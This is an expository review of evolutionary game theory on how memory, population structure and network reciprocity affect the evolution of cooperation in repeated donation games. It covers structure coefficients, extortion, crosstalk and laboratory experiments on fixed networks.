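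On a graph with τ = 10, unconditional cooperators need b/c above 10. Reactive-1 rules lower this to (5 × 10 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 3.4, and memory-1 rules lower it to about 1.9. As τ becomes large, whether positive or negative, the formula tends to L, which is 5 for reactive-1 rules and 2.2 for memory-1 rules. A well-mixed population of N individuals has τ = −(N − 1), so these are also the critical ratios for a very large well-mixed population. The graph with τ = 10 therefore helps less when the rules can respond to more. It lowers the requirement from 5 to 3.4 for reactive-1 rules, but only from 2.2 to 1.9 for memory-1 rules.

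### What L measures

The formula follows from a general result about selection in structured populations. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, under weak selection almost any population structure affects a contest between two strategies through one number, the *structure coefficient* σ. Selection favours strategy X over strategy Y if

σs(X,X) + s(X,Y) > s(Y,X) + σs(Y,Y),

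where s(X,Y) is what X earns against Y. The coefficient σ is the extra weight that clustering gives to encounters between players with the same strategy. It is 1 in a large well-mixed population and (k + 1)/(k − 1) on a large graph of degree k under death-birth updating. Tarnita, Wage and Nowak (2011), in *Multiple strategies in structured populations*, extended the theory to any number of strategies. When exploration is rare, the strategies that gain are those for which the left side exceeds the right side on average over all rivals.

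In the donation game, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates. Two players using the same rule each earn b − c times their cooperation rate. When two different rules meet, the one that cooperates less often earns more, and the gap is b + c times the difference in their cooperation rates. Weighting each rule's advantage by how often it cooperates with itself, and adding up, gives the condition for selection to raise cooperation,

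σ(b − c)V > (b + c)W.

V adds up, over all pairs of rules, the squared difference between how often each rule cooperates with itself. It measures how much there is to gain from a rule that gets on well with its own kind. W measures exploitation. For each pair, it multiplies the same difference by how much more often the rule that is more cooperative with itself cooperates when the two meet. Rearranging the condition gives the formula above, with

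τ = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1) and L = (V + W)/(V − W).

For ALLC against ALLD, V and W are both 1, so L is infinite and the critical ratio is τ. For tit-for-tat against ALLD in an endless game, W is 0 because the loss in the first round no longer counts. L is then 1, and the critical ratio is 1 on every graph. Adding ALLC to this contest brings in one pair where a cooperator loses heavily, and raises V to 2 and W to 1.

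| Rules in the population | V | W | L | Critical ratio, large well-mixed population | Critical ratio, τ = 10 | Critical ratio, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC and ALLD | 1 | 1 | infinite | none | 10 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat and ALLD | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLC, tit-for-tat and ALLD | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| All deterministic reactive-1 rules | 12 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| All deterministic memory-1 rules | – | – | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

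In the three-rule row, the critical ratio is the point where selection raises cooperation above two thirds. Chance alone would produce two thirds because two of the three rules cooperate with themselves.

The full set of reactive-1 rules adds some less sensible strategies. One is a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting and so never cooperates with its own kind. Another does the opposite of what its partner last did, so it exploits ALLC and lets ALLD exploit it. This contrary rule accounts for half of W and raises L from 3 to 5. The critical ratio for "reciprocity on a graph" therefore depends on the whole set of competitors. In a large well-mixed population, it goes from 1 to 3 to 5 as that set changes, even though tit-for-tat behaves the same way throughout.

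### Dense graphs

On dense graphs τ is negative, so no positive b/c favours unconditional cooperators. Selection there favours *spite*, where individuals harm others at a cost to themselves. With memory, the critical ratio becomes positive if τ is below −5 for reactive-1 rules, or below about −2.2 for memory-1 rules.

Sun and colleagues checked their thresholds with simulations on random regular and scale-free networks of 50 nodes, with average degrees of 10 and 30 and selection strength 0.005. For a regular graph of 50 nodes, Allen and Nowak's exact formula gives τ = 16 at degree 10 and τ = −144 at degree 30. Between the same two degrees, the critical ratio rises from 3.9 to 5.2 for reactive-1 rules and from 2.0 to 2.2 for memory-1 rules. Tripling the degree therefore rules out cooperation between unconditional strategies but raises the critical ratio for memory-1 rules by only about a tenth.

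### Mistakes, memory length and game length

Sun and colleagues find that, for deterministic reactive-1 rules in an endless game, L becomes infinite if players make mistakes at any rate above zero. Repeated play then gives no advantage, and the critical ratio returns to τ, as if the players had no memory.

The sums V and W show why. Without mistakes, tit-for-tat always cooperates with itself, and suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperates with itself. With even a tiny error rate, both cooperate half the time, whatever their first moves. This lowers V from 12 to 8, while W stays at 8. Higher error rates shrink both sums by the same factor, so they remain equal.

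Memory-1 rules do better because some of them can recover from errors. Murase and colleagues list how often each of the 16 deterministic memory-1 rules cooperates with itself when errors are rare. Three cooperate almost all the time: ALLC, win-stay-lose-shift, and a rule that cooperates unless both players have just defected. L for deterministic memory-1 rules therefore stays positive when the error rate is small. It turns negative as errors become more frequent, and repeated play then makes cooperation harder than a single round would. If L were −20, the critical ratio at τ = 10 would be 19.9 instead of 10.

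Sun and colleagues also study stochastic rules, which set the probability of each response instead of fixing it. For these rules, L rises steadily with the error rate. Across a wide range of conditions, the deterministic families promoted cooperation more than the stochastic ones. Randomness is often thought to help because generous tit-for-tat uses it to forgive mistakes, but that is one carefully chosen rule, while L averages over the whole family, including many rules whose randomness achieves nothing.

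Longer games usually lower L, except in the deterministic reactive-1 family, where L is lowest at a continuation probability of about 0.9. In endless games without mistakes, longer memory also lowers L, and memory-n rules always have a lower L than reactive-n rules. In short games, players have too little history for extra memory to help. Reactive-1 rules do better than memory-1 rules when games are short or errors are frequent.

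William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in an endlessly repeated game gains nothing by remembering more than its opponent does. This is compatible with a benefit from longer memory, because their result concerns one pair of players, while L depends on how rules fare across a population, including against their own kind. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) studies *partner* strategies, which never defect first and against which no opponent can earn more than by cooperating fully. To be a partner, a player who reacts only to how many times its opponent defected in the last n rounds must reduce its cooperation probability by at least c/(nb) for each defection. With b = 2c, a player who remembers one round can forgive a defection at most half the time. A player who remembers two rounds can cooperate three quarters of the time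 after one defection in those rounds, and half the time after two defections. Longer memory therefore allows a milder response to an isolated mistake. The analysis has no graph, and it cannot explain why longer memory helps when nobody makes mistakes.

All of these values of L assume rare exploration and weak selection. The assumption of rare exploration matters even without a graph. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak report in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) that one-round memory normally needs b/c above two for high levels of cooperation, close to the 2.2 above. With intermediate mutation rates, high levels evolve even when b/c is only slightly above one, partly because a steady supply of different strategies makes defectors less stable. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) also finds almost full cooperation among memory-1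 strategies in settings that would normally lead to defection. If more exploration helps this much in a well-mixed population, a graph may add even less when exploration is more common, but Sun and colleagues' formula does not cover that case.

### No permanent winner

A formula for the average cooperation rate does not show which strategies are in use. If the set of possible strategies is large enough, no strategy stays in use permanently. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (van Veelen, García and colleagues, 2012) allowed any strategy that a *finite automaton* can carry out. An automaton has internal states, each of which specifies an action, and moves between them according to what the partner does. Tit-for-tat needs two states and ALLD needs one. An automaton can have any finite number of states, so the set of strategies is infinite.

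In a population without structure, they found endless oscillation between cooperation and defection, with defection more frequent. Every strategy has neutral mutants, which behave exactly as it does in the current population, and each of these mutants can be exploited by some third strategy. The simplest example of this *indirect invasion* is the drift from tit-for-tat to ALLC, followed by invasion by ALLD. Defectors can be invaded in the same way. Suspicious tit-for-tat never cooperates among defectors, so it can spread there by drift. An ALLC player who meets it loses c in the first round, but the partner cooperates from then on. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the ALLC player earns 17 over the encounter, while two suspicious players earn 0 from each other.

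García and van Veelen (2018) state in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilised by some sequence of mutants, and that if the set of strategies is not finite, populations move between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. A simulation with only a few strategies can therefore show a stable winner that would not survive if slightly more strategies were included.

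Van Veelen and colleagues then added population structure as *assortment*, meaning that individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance. A little assortment combined with a lot of repetition produced a high average level of cooperation. This is good evidence that clustering and reciprocity reinforce each other, and that reciprocity alone may not be enough when strategies are open-ended. But assortment is an abstract quantity in this model, which has no fixed neighbours. For one-shot donation games, the rule b/c > k corresponds to an assortment of 1/k, so a degree of 10 gives 0.1. This holds for death-birth updating, and other update rules generate less assortment or none that helps cooperators.

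### A rule built to dominate

Wang and Li (2024), in *Dominant strategy in repeated games on networks*, tried to design a memory-1 strategy that closes off the indirect route through ALLC. They call a strategy dominant if no rival has an advantage over it in the σ condition above. Their reasoning has three steps:

- The strategy must earn the full reward against itself. It therefore cooperates for certain after mutual cooperation, and it must have some way back from mutual defection.
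- It must not be neutral with ALLC. If it defects by accident and the partner goes on cooperating, it continues to defect, so it earns more than ALLC when the two meet.
- It must not lose too much to ALLD, which does more harm to it than any other rival. This limits how often it may cooperate after the partner has defected.

The resulting strategy is called "Cooperate-Stay-Defect-Tolerate". After the partner cooperates, the player repeats its own last action, and after the partner defects, it cooperates with limited probability. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same form, but it always cooperates after mutual defection, which is too tolerant in many settings.

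In the donation game on a large graph with death-birth updating, there is no limit on tolerance if b/c is above k, because even unconditional cooperation (ALLC) beats ALLD there. Below k, the limit depends on both b/c and σ. With b/c = 1.5, a player who never cooperates after being exploited may cooperate after mutual defection less than a quarter of the time in a large well-mixed population, but up to half the time on a graph of degree 4. Win-stay, lose-shift qualifies only if b/c exceeds (3k + 1)/(k + 3), which is 1.86 at degree 4 and approaches 3 in a large well-mixed population.

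Wang and Li ran simulations on random regular graphs of degree 6, with payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b = 5 and c = 3. At this b/c ratio of 1.67, win-stay, lose-shift loses to ALLD. They tested a strategy that always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 0.2 after mutual defection, and otherwise defects. It had the highest fixation probability against ALLD, tit-for-tat and ALLC, both separately and in mixtures of four to six strategies. Every strategy began with an equal share of the population.

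"Dominant" here still allows ties. The new strategy and win-stay, lose-shift always cooperate with each other, so they have identical fixation probabilities when no other strategies are present. A population can therefore drift from the new strategy to win-stay, lose-shift, which ALLD can then invade. Wang and Li find that including ALLD from the start helps, because it eliminates the overly tolerant players before they can take over. This keeps ALLC from taking over but does not solve the broader problem that García and van Veelen describe. Wang and Li's proof also depends on weak selection, and they leave open whether the new strategy would dominate under strong selection.

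### When population structure favours exploiters

Strong selection can reverse the effect of population structure. Murase and colleagues compared a well-mixed population of 120 individuals with 60 groups of two. Individuals played endless games within their group and mostly imitated its members, but occasionally copied someone from another group. All 16 deterministic memory-1 response patterns could appear, and errors were rare.

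With b/c = 1.5, the grouped population cooperated more than the well-mixed one. ALLD and Grim made up almost all of the well-mixed population, while tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift also appeared in the grouped one. A single tit-for-tat player's chance of taking over a population of defectors was about 0.5 in the grouped population and 0.18 in the well-mixed one. A tit-for-tat player paired with a defector earns the same as the defector, and pairs of tit-for-tat players earn more than pairs of defectors.

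With b/c = 3, the well-mixed population used win-stay, lose-shift almost all the time, while the grouped population most often used ALLD and Grim. The difference came from a rule that defects except after mutual defection. With c = 1, this rule earns 5/3 against a win-stay, lose-shift player, who earns 1/3. It cannot invade a large well-mixed population, because win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 from each other. In a group of two, however, the two players compare only 5/3 with 1/3, so copying within the group favours the invading rule. Copying between groups favours win-stay, lose-shift, because its players earn 2 each when paired together and players of the invading rule earn only 1, but this advantage is too small unless b/c exceeds 5. Once the invading rule has spread, ALLD replaces it.

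Murase and colleagues show that when selection is equally strong within and between groups, a large grouped population favours whichever of two strategies is risk-dominant. This corresponds to σ = 1, so these groups do not add the extra weight that death-birth updating on a sparse graph gives to encounters between players using the same strategy. They do intensify local competition, which makes harming a rival advantageous, much as birth-death updating does. The result is a reason for caution about population structure in general, more than a prediction about fixed graphs.

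### Reactive strategies on a lattice

Lattice simulations that do not assume weak selection give evidence in favour of cooperation. *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations of 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 square lattice, each with four neighbours. Every player had a random reactive-1 strategy, which cooperates with probability p after the neighbour cooperated and with probability q after the neighbour defected. Players copied the strategies of more successful neighbours, with some noise.

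Their strongest standard dilemma has payoffs equal to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Its b/c ratio of 2 is half the threshold in the b/c > k rule, and below the 2.3 that Sun and colleagues' formula gives for deterministic reactive-1 rules at this degree. Almost all players still ended up cooperating. Cooperation and the average p and q fell at first, but then players with high p formed compact clusters and expanded. The survivors had p near 1 and q near 0, close to tit-for-tat. The clusters withstood defectors because their members rarely helped a neighbour who had just defected.

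So both mechanisms seem to be at work, with clusters made of reciprocators. How much each contributes is hard to say, because Miyaji and colleagues compare their results only with a well-mixed population of unconditional players, and not with reactive players without the lattice, who might also have cooperated at this ratio. The simulations also add no new strategies after the start, so they show which of 10,000 initial strategies prevails but cannot show the later drift and invasion that undo tit-for-tat in the models above.

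### Extortion

Memory also makes new forms of exploitation possible. Press and Dyson discovered *zero-determinant* strategies, memory-1 strategies that force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some of these are *extortionate*, meaning that the extortioner's payoff is always χ times its partner's, where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. The partner can then raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's even more. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) examines how extortioners fare on graphs when they compete with ALLC and ALLD. The table gives the average payoff per round for b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and χ = 1.5.

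| | Partner extorts | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner earns | 0 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Cooperator earns | 0.73 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Defector earns | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

An extortioner never earns less than its partner, but two extortioners earn nothing from each other, so they do badly where individuals copy successful neighbours. On a square lattice and on a scale-free network, under both imitation and birth-death updating, extortioners died out whenever b/c was high enough for clusters of cooperators to survive. Otherwise, only defectors and extortioners were left. These two earn the same from each other, so the outcome depended on random drift, and the population usually ended in pure defection.

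Extortion does worse when the population includes a strategy that resists it. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) derives long-term frequencies under weak selection and rare mutation. Extortioners with a large enough χ can make up half the population when competing with unconditional cooperators, but once unbending players are added, extortioners cannot dominate however large χ is. The unbending players' long-term share remains nearly constant.

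Szolnoki and Perc found something quite different when players did not copy anyone. Under *myopic best response*, a player considers another strategy at random, works out what it would earn against its current neighbours, and tends to switch if that is more. With only ALLC and ALLD available, the lattice does not help cooperators, because a player with four neighbours saves 4c by defecting, whatever the neighbours do. Cooperators disappeared from the simulations once b/c fell to about 12, and they survived above that ratio only because the cost was so small that the slight randomness in switching could outweigh it.

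When extortion was also available, cooperators survived down to b/c = 2. Extortioners and defectors earn the same from each other, so extortioners appear among defectors by chance and gradually form patches. With the payoffs in the table, a player with two extortionate and two defecting neighbours earns 2 × 0.73 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.45 by cooperating, and nothing by defecting or extorting. Cooperation therefore becomes worthwhile next to extortioners. Defectors can then take over the area again, because a defector earns 1.5 from a cooperator while an extortioner earns 1.09, and the cycle restarts. When defection is excluded, cooperators and extortioners settle into a checkerboard pattern.

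Cooperators persist in this case because giving in to an extortioner earns a higher payoff than refusing, not because of clustering or mutual reciprocity. This result comes only from simulations with three strategies, and Szolnoki and Perc left out tit-for-tat to keep the analysis clear. In a second study, *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), they added tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. Again, neither ALLC nor extortion survived under imitation at any payoffs, but all five strategies could coexist under myopic updating.

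## One action for all neighbours or a separate action for each

In most of the models so far, a player plays a separate repeated game with each neighbour, so it can stop helping a defector and still help the others. In many other models and network experiments, a player chooses one action per round for all its neighbours. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, for example, a player either cooperates with all its k neighbours, at a total cost of kc, or with none of them.

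"Reciprocity on a graph" therefore covers two mechanisms. Take k = 4, b = 3 and c = 1 again, and suppose that one of a reciprocator's neighbours starts to defect. With a separate action for each neighbour, the reciprocator stops giving the defector 3 units a round, and its other neighbours see no change. With a single action, it can punish the defector only by defecting against all four neighbours, which withholds 12 units a round, 9 of them from cooperators. Those cooperators see it defect and may retaliate.

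### One mistake on a ring

A conditional cooperator with a single action for all its neighbours has to decide how many defecting neighbours to tolerate. The nearest single-action equivalent of tit-for-tat tolerates none and cooperates only if all its neighbours cooperated in the previous round. Suppose seven such players sit on a ring, numbered in order, and player 1 defects once by mistake.

| Round | Players who defect | Number of defectors |
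|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| 7 onwards | everybody | 7 |

Retaliation spreads outwards by one player per round. It also spreads back, because a player who retaliates provokes the neighbour they are retaliating against. From round 7, nobody cooperates again. On a ring with an even number of players, the odd-numbered and even-numbered players instead end up taking turns to defect, so half the population defects in every round.

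If the players used ordinary tit-for-tat, with a separate action for each neighbour, the same mistake would set off alternating defections only on player 1's two edges. The other five edges would stay fully cooperative.

Defection spreads faster when players have more neighbours, and a sparse graph delays the breakdown without preventing it. On a large square lattice, the number of players defecting s rounds after the mistake is (s + 1)², which is 4 after one round and 121 after ten. If all seven players neighbour each other, everybody defects by round 3.

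Now suppose that each player on the lattice defects only if at least two neighbours defected. A single mistake does no further damage, because no player sees two defectors. But a lone player who always defects also goes unpunished. It earns 12 a round from its four neighbours, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 8. The difference of 4 is the cost kc that the defector saves.

Defectors can occupy a fifth of the lattice and go unpunished if they are spaced so that every cooperator has exactly one defecting neighbour. No cooperator then has reason to retaliate, although the defectors earn 12 and the cooperators only 5. The tolerant strategy does deter defectors who are close together. If two constant defectors are diagonally adjacent, their two shared neighbours start to defect, and each defector's income falls to 6.

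### Players who are too patient to punish

A threat to punish also works only if the punisher is willing to carry it out. *Efficiency in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2013) studies players who choose one action for all their neighbours, see only those neighbours' actions and cannot communicate. Each player knows its neighbours but not the rest of the graph.

The simplest rule for such players is a trigger strategy, in which a player cooperates until any neighbour defects and then defects against everybody forever. Let w be the weight that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Two conditions must hold in the donation game:

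- A player whose neighbours all cooperate must prefer to continue, which requires w > c/b, the same condition as for tit-for-tat.
- A player who has just seen one neighbour defect must prefer to punish. If it defects now, it earns (k − 1)b from its other neighbours, and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates for one more round and then defects, it earns (k − 1)b − kc now and (k − 1)b in the next round. Punishing at once is better if kc > w(k − 1)b.

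Together these give

c/b < w < (c/b) × k/(k − 1).

With b/c = 3, the trigger strategy works on a ring if w is between 0.33 and 0.67. With four neighbours the upper limit falls to 0.44, and with ten it falls to 0.37. Above the limit, players care too much about the future to punish, because they would lose the cooperation of neighbours who have done nothing wrong. If players instead choose a separate action for each neighbour, a higher w only makes reciprocity easier.

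Patient players can get around this by splitting the rounds into several independent games, a technique that Nava and Piccione take from earlier work by Glenn Ellison. At w = 0.9 with four neighbours, players could split the rounds into eight games, with rounds 1, 9, 17 and so on forming the first and rounds 2, 10, 18 and so on forming the second. The weight on the next round of the same game is then 0.9⁸ = 0.43, which is inside the range. A mistake ends cooperation in only one of the eight games, but cooperation in that game never returns.

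Nava and Piccione also construct a rule under which cooperation does return. The two players on each edge count how many defections each owes the other. If one defects while the other cooperates, the cooperator owes one defection in return. A player defects against everybody whenever it owes a defection to anybody, and carrying out an owed defection removes it from the count. If two neighbours defect at the same time when neither owes the other anything, the count stays at zero for both.

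On the ring of seven, player 1's mistake now leads players 2 and 7 to defect in round 2, players 3 and 6 in round 3, and players 4 and 5 in round 4. Players 4 and 5 defect against each other simultaneously, so their defections cancel out and neither retaliates. From round 5, everybody cooperates. Player 1 doesn't retaliate against player 2 because it knows that player 2 was responding to player 1's own mistake. The strict rule fails because it doesn't distinguish punishments from new offences.

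The proof that this always works, on any graph and after any sequence of mistakes, needs players who give the distant future as much weight as the present. The debts can grow without limit, and an impatient player who faced a long run of punishment would stop cooperating. For impatient players, Nava and Piccione limit the debts to two and obtain weaker results:

- If the graph has no cycles, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, and it returns after any mistake.
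- If the graph may have cycles and players think every graph possible, an equilibrium with full cooperation still exists. Players always expect cooperation to return after a mistake, but it may not.

Square lattices and most other sparse graphs in this literature are full of cycles, so the weaker guarantee applies to them. The main result of the published version, *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014), concerns players who think every graph is possible. All these results show that an equilibrium exists, but they give no reason to think that evolution or a learning algorithm would find the rule, which requires every player to keep the same accounts.

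Results from group games without a graph also suggest that cooperation is easier in small neighbourhoods. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) analyses repeated public goods games in which each player either contributes to the whole group or does not. Longer memory made it easier for cooperation to evolve, especially in small groups.

### Conditional cooperators that recognise defectors

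Retaliation need not spread if neighbours can tell a punisher from a defector. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) shows how much this distinction matters. In its model, each player on a square lattice belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. In each group, contributors put 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all five members. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

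A conditional cooperator of type Cⱼ contributes to a group only if at least j of the other four members are cooperators of any type. C₀ always contributes, and C₄ contributes only if the group contains no defectors. A player can contribute to one group and withhold from another in the same round, so it doesn't have to use a single action for all neighbours. Players respond to one another's types, not to past actions.

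When only C₀ players and defectors competed, the cooperators died out if r was 3.75 or less. Adding types that cooperate more cautiously lowered this threshold. When C₀, C₄ and defection each began with a third of the lattice, defectors disappeared even at r barely above 1. Szolnoki and Perc compare two players on either side of a border and estimate the threshold for type j as r = 5 − j. The threshold falls as j rises because a more cautious player contributes only to groups with enough other cooperators. For C₀ the estimate is 5, well above the simulated 3.75, so the formula predicts the trend better than the values.

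When its only rivals are defectors, C₄ succeeds because its players never contribute to a group that contains a defector. Defectors therefore earn nothing. A C₄ player on a straight border with defectors still has one group without any, the group centred on the neighbour behind it, and earns r − 1 there. The border players shield the C₄ players behind them and keep cooperating with them. In simulations at r = 1.05, defectors ended up in isolated bubbles that shrank and vanished.

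When all six strategies competed at low r, defectors first eliminated types C₀ to C₃ and then lost to C₄. At r = 4.5, every cooperative type withstood the defectors. Once the defectors were gone, the remaining types behaved identically, and one of them took over at random.

Szolnoki and Perc argue that the mechanism fails in a well-mixed population, because nearly every group would contain a defector and C₄ players would never contribute. This seems right if groups are large or cooperators rare. But if groups of five formed at random, a C₄ player would sometimes be in a group of only C₄ players and earn r − 1, while defectors would still earn nothing. With half the population C₄, this would happen in about one in sixteen of a C₄ player's groups, whereas the lattice makes such groups common.

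The stronger assumption is that players know each other's types. An inactive C₄ player still counts as a cooperator to its other neighbours, so its refusal to help a defector never sets off retaliation. Szolnoki and Perc describe this as a signal of willingness to cooperate, which need not be a firm promise. A player who saw only past actions could not tell an inactive cooperator from a defector, and a defector who could fake the signal would collect contributions again. The debt counts in Nava and Piccione's rule achieve the same result using only observed actions, but require much more bookkeeping.

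### Separate memories that interfere with each other

Players who can act separately towards each neighbour may still let one neighbour's behaviour affect how they treat another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) models this as *crosstalk*. Each player has a separate memory for each neighbour, but before each interaction, with probability γ, the player's state towards its previous partner replaces its state towards the current one. Bob may then defect against Alice because Charlie has just defected against him. The cause could be confusion, or a tendency to pass on the treatment one has received.

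With any crosstalk, one constant defector eventually turns every tit-for-tat player into a defector, whatever the graph. In Reiter and colleagues' example on a 5 × 5 lattice with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, a single defector ended cooperation among 24 tit-for-tat players. The defector keeps adding defections, and tit-for-tat replaces a defection with cooperation only if the partner cooperates first. With generous tit-for-tat, which here forgave a third of defections, only players near the defector lost much.

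The graph affects how much crosstalk the generous players can tolerate. With 16 players, one of them a defector, the others out-earned the defector for γ up to 0.85 on a circle and up to 0.41 on a complete graph. Reiter and colleagues explain that with few neighbours, the previous partner is often also the current one, and then crosstalk changes nothing. This happens with probability 1/k, which is one half on the circle and one in fifteen on the complete graph. Multiplying each limit by the share of crosstalk that comes from a different partner gives 0.43 and 0.38. These are close, so most of the circle's advantage comes from less confusion between partners. Clustering of strategies plays no part, because no player changes strategy in this comparison.

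The more neighbours players have, and the more crosstalk there is, the less generous they can be before a defector out-earns them. When Reiter and colleagues let strategies evolve by imitation, with b = 10, c = 1 and γ = 0.5, generous tit-for-tat evolved on the circle and the lattice but not on the complete graph.

In these models the rate of crosstalk is fixed. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025) let players learn whether to connect their games. Each player took part in two repeated donation games at once, with benefits of 5 and 3 and a cost of 1, and regularly compared its payoff with what a random alternative strategy would have earned. When the two games were with different partners, players cooperated less than when they played one game at a time. This difference disappeared when players had to treat the games as independent. In an experiment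 with 316 students in the UK, playing two games at once also reduced cooperation, whether the partners were the same or different. Agents that can choose a separate action for each neighbour therefore may not reciprocate with each one separately.

### Treating neighbours differently without remembering

An agent can choose a separate action for each neighbour without remembering what they did, or remember what they did without choosing separate actions. In *Evolution of cooperation with contextualized behavior* (2022), Qi Su, Alex McAvoy and Joshua Plotkin studied agents who behave differently in different social contexts. Such an agent might cooperate with colleagues and defect against neighbours on its street, but it doesn't respond to what any of them did before. Even a small number of contexts allowed cooperation to evolve on many graphs that would otherwise prevent it, and more contexts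 lowered the requirement for cooperation by orders of magnitude.

Suppose that everybody has twelve neighbours, four in each of three contexts, and that players copy how to behave in a context only from their neighbours in that context. Under weak selection, a player's earnings in the other two contexts are unrelated to its behaviour in this one, and they average out. Each context then acts as a separate graph of degree 4, so the b/c > k rule requires a ratio above 4 instead of 12. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for populations divided into distinct groups, where the division reduces the effective number of neighbours.

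Su, McAvoy and Plotkin also let players copy what someone did in one context and use it in another. Plotkin says in Lokmat Times' *Context-dependent behaviour makes cooperation flourish, says study* that this tends to help cooperation in all contexts at once, even if cooperation wouldn't spread in any of them alone. In a population of six with a single context, roughly half of all possible networks favour spite.

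Contexts help because players copy successful neighbours, which lets cooperators cluster within each context. An agent that adjusts to its own payoff gets no such benefit. Without memory, defecting against any one neighbour saves c and changes nothing else, so separate actions only give the agent more ways to defect. *Edge Games* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, a public goods game in which each edge chooses whether to cooperate and switches when the alternative has a higher payoff. In this game, cooperation spreads over the whole network if r exceeds the network's largest degree. But a contribution of 1 to a group of k edges returns r/k to the contributor, so above this threshold contributing raises the contributor's own payoff and there is no dilemma.

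Separate actions also make the choice harder. Wu and colleagues point out that a node with 11 neighbours has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations of actions, compared with two if it must treat all of them alike.

According to Rutgers (2026), Morozov and Feigel found in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) that cooperation can emerge without genetic ties if a player's strategy depends on who the opponent is.

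### Fewer neighbours mean more frequent meetings

A sparse graph can also help reciprocity by bringing the same partners together more often. The models above usually assume that w doesn't depend on degree, which is reasonable if agents play all their neighbours in every step. It is less reasonable if an agent meets only one randomly chosen neighbour in each step and values a payoff one step later at g times its present value.

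The chance that the next meeting with a particular neighbour comes exactly t steps later is (1/k)(1 − 1/k)ᵗ⁻¹. A payoff at that meeting is worth gᵗ as much as one now. Adding up over all t gives the average weight on the next meeting,

w = (g/k) / (1 − g(1 − 1/k)).

Tit-for-tat resists defectors if w > c/b. Substituting and rearranging gives

b/c > 1 + k(1 − g)/g.

| Degree k | Weight on next meeting, g = 0.9 | Critical b/c, g = 0.9 | Critical b/c, g = 0.5 |
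|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.818 | 1.22 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.692 | 1.44 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 2.11 | 11 |
| 31 | 0.225 | 4.44 | 32 |

With b/c = 3 and g = 0.9, tit-for-tat is stable if each agent has fewer than 18 neighbours. In a population of 32, it is therefore stable on a graph of degree 4 but not on the complete graph, where k = 31. Clustering does not affect this result, because agents do not copy each other and the calculation concerns a single pair of neighbours.

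The critical ratio rises linearly with k, much as it does in the b/c > k rule. At g = 0.5 it is k + 1, so someone who measured only how the required b/c changes with degree could easily mistake reciprocity for clustering. If agents played all their neighbours in every step, the weight would be g at any degree, so for g = 0.9 the critical ratio would stay at 1.11.

The calculation assumes perfect memory. On average, a player with 31 neighbours must remember each partner's last action for 31 steps, compared with 4 steps for a player with four neighbours. If error rates rise with the number of partners, the sparse graph would have an even larger advantage.

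## Human experiments on fixed networks

People remember what their neighbours did and react to it. Experimenters have placed about three thousand people on the kinds of graph that the theory uses. Subjects sit at separate computers, and software gives each an anonymous position on a graph. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours for money over repeated rounds, and nobody tells them which rule to follow. In the main experiments, each subject chooses one action per round for all neighbours.

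### Lattices that made no difference

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) divided 400 biology students into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice whose opposite edges were joined, so everyone had four neighbours. From each neighbour, a subject earned €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection, €0.40 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10, plus a fixed €0.10 that does not affect the incentives.

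In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same throughout. In the other 10, the software moved everybody to a random position before each round. Cooperation began at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with changing ones, then declined at about the same pace in both. No stable clusters of cooperators formed.

Traulsen and colleagues attribute this result to spontaneous switching. Cooperators defected 28 per cent of the time after a round in which all four neighbours had cooperated, and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time after a round in which all four had defected. In their simulations, players who switched this often cooperated at nearly the same rate with fixed and changing neighbours. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the experiment, likewise concludes that such exploration keeps clusters from sustaining cooperation over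 the length of a laboratory session.

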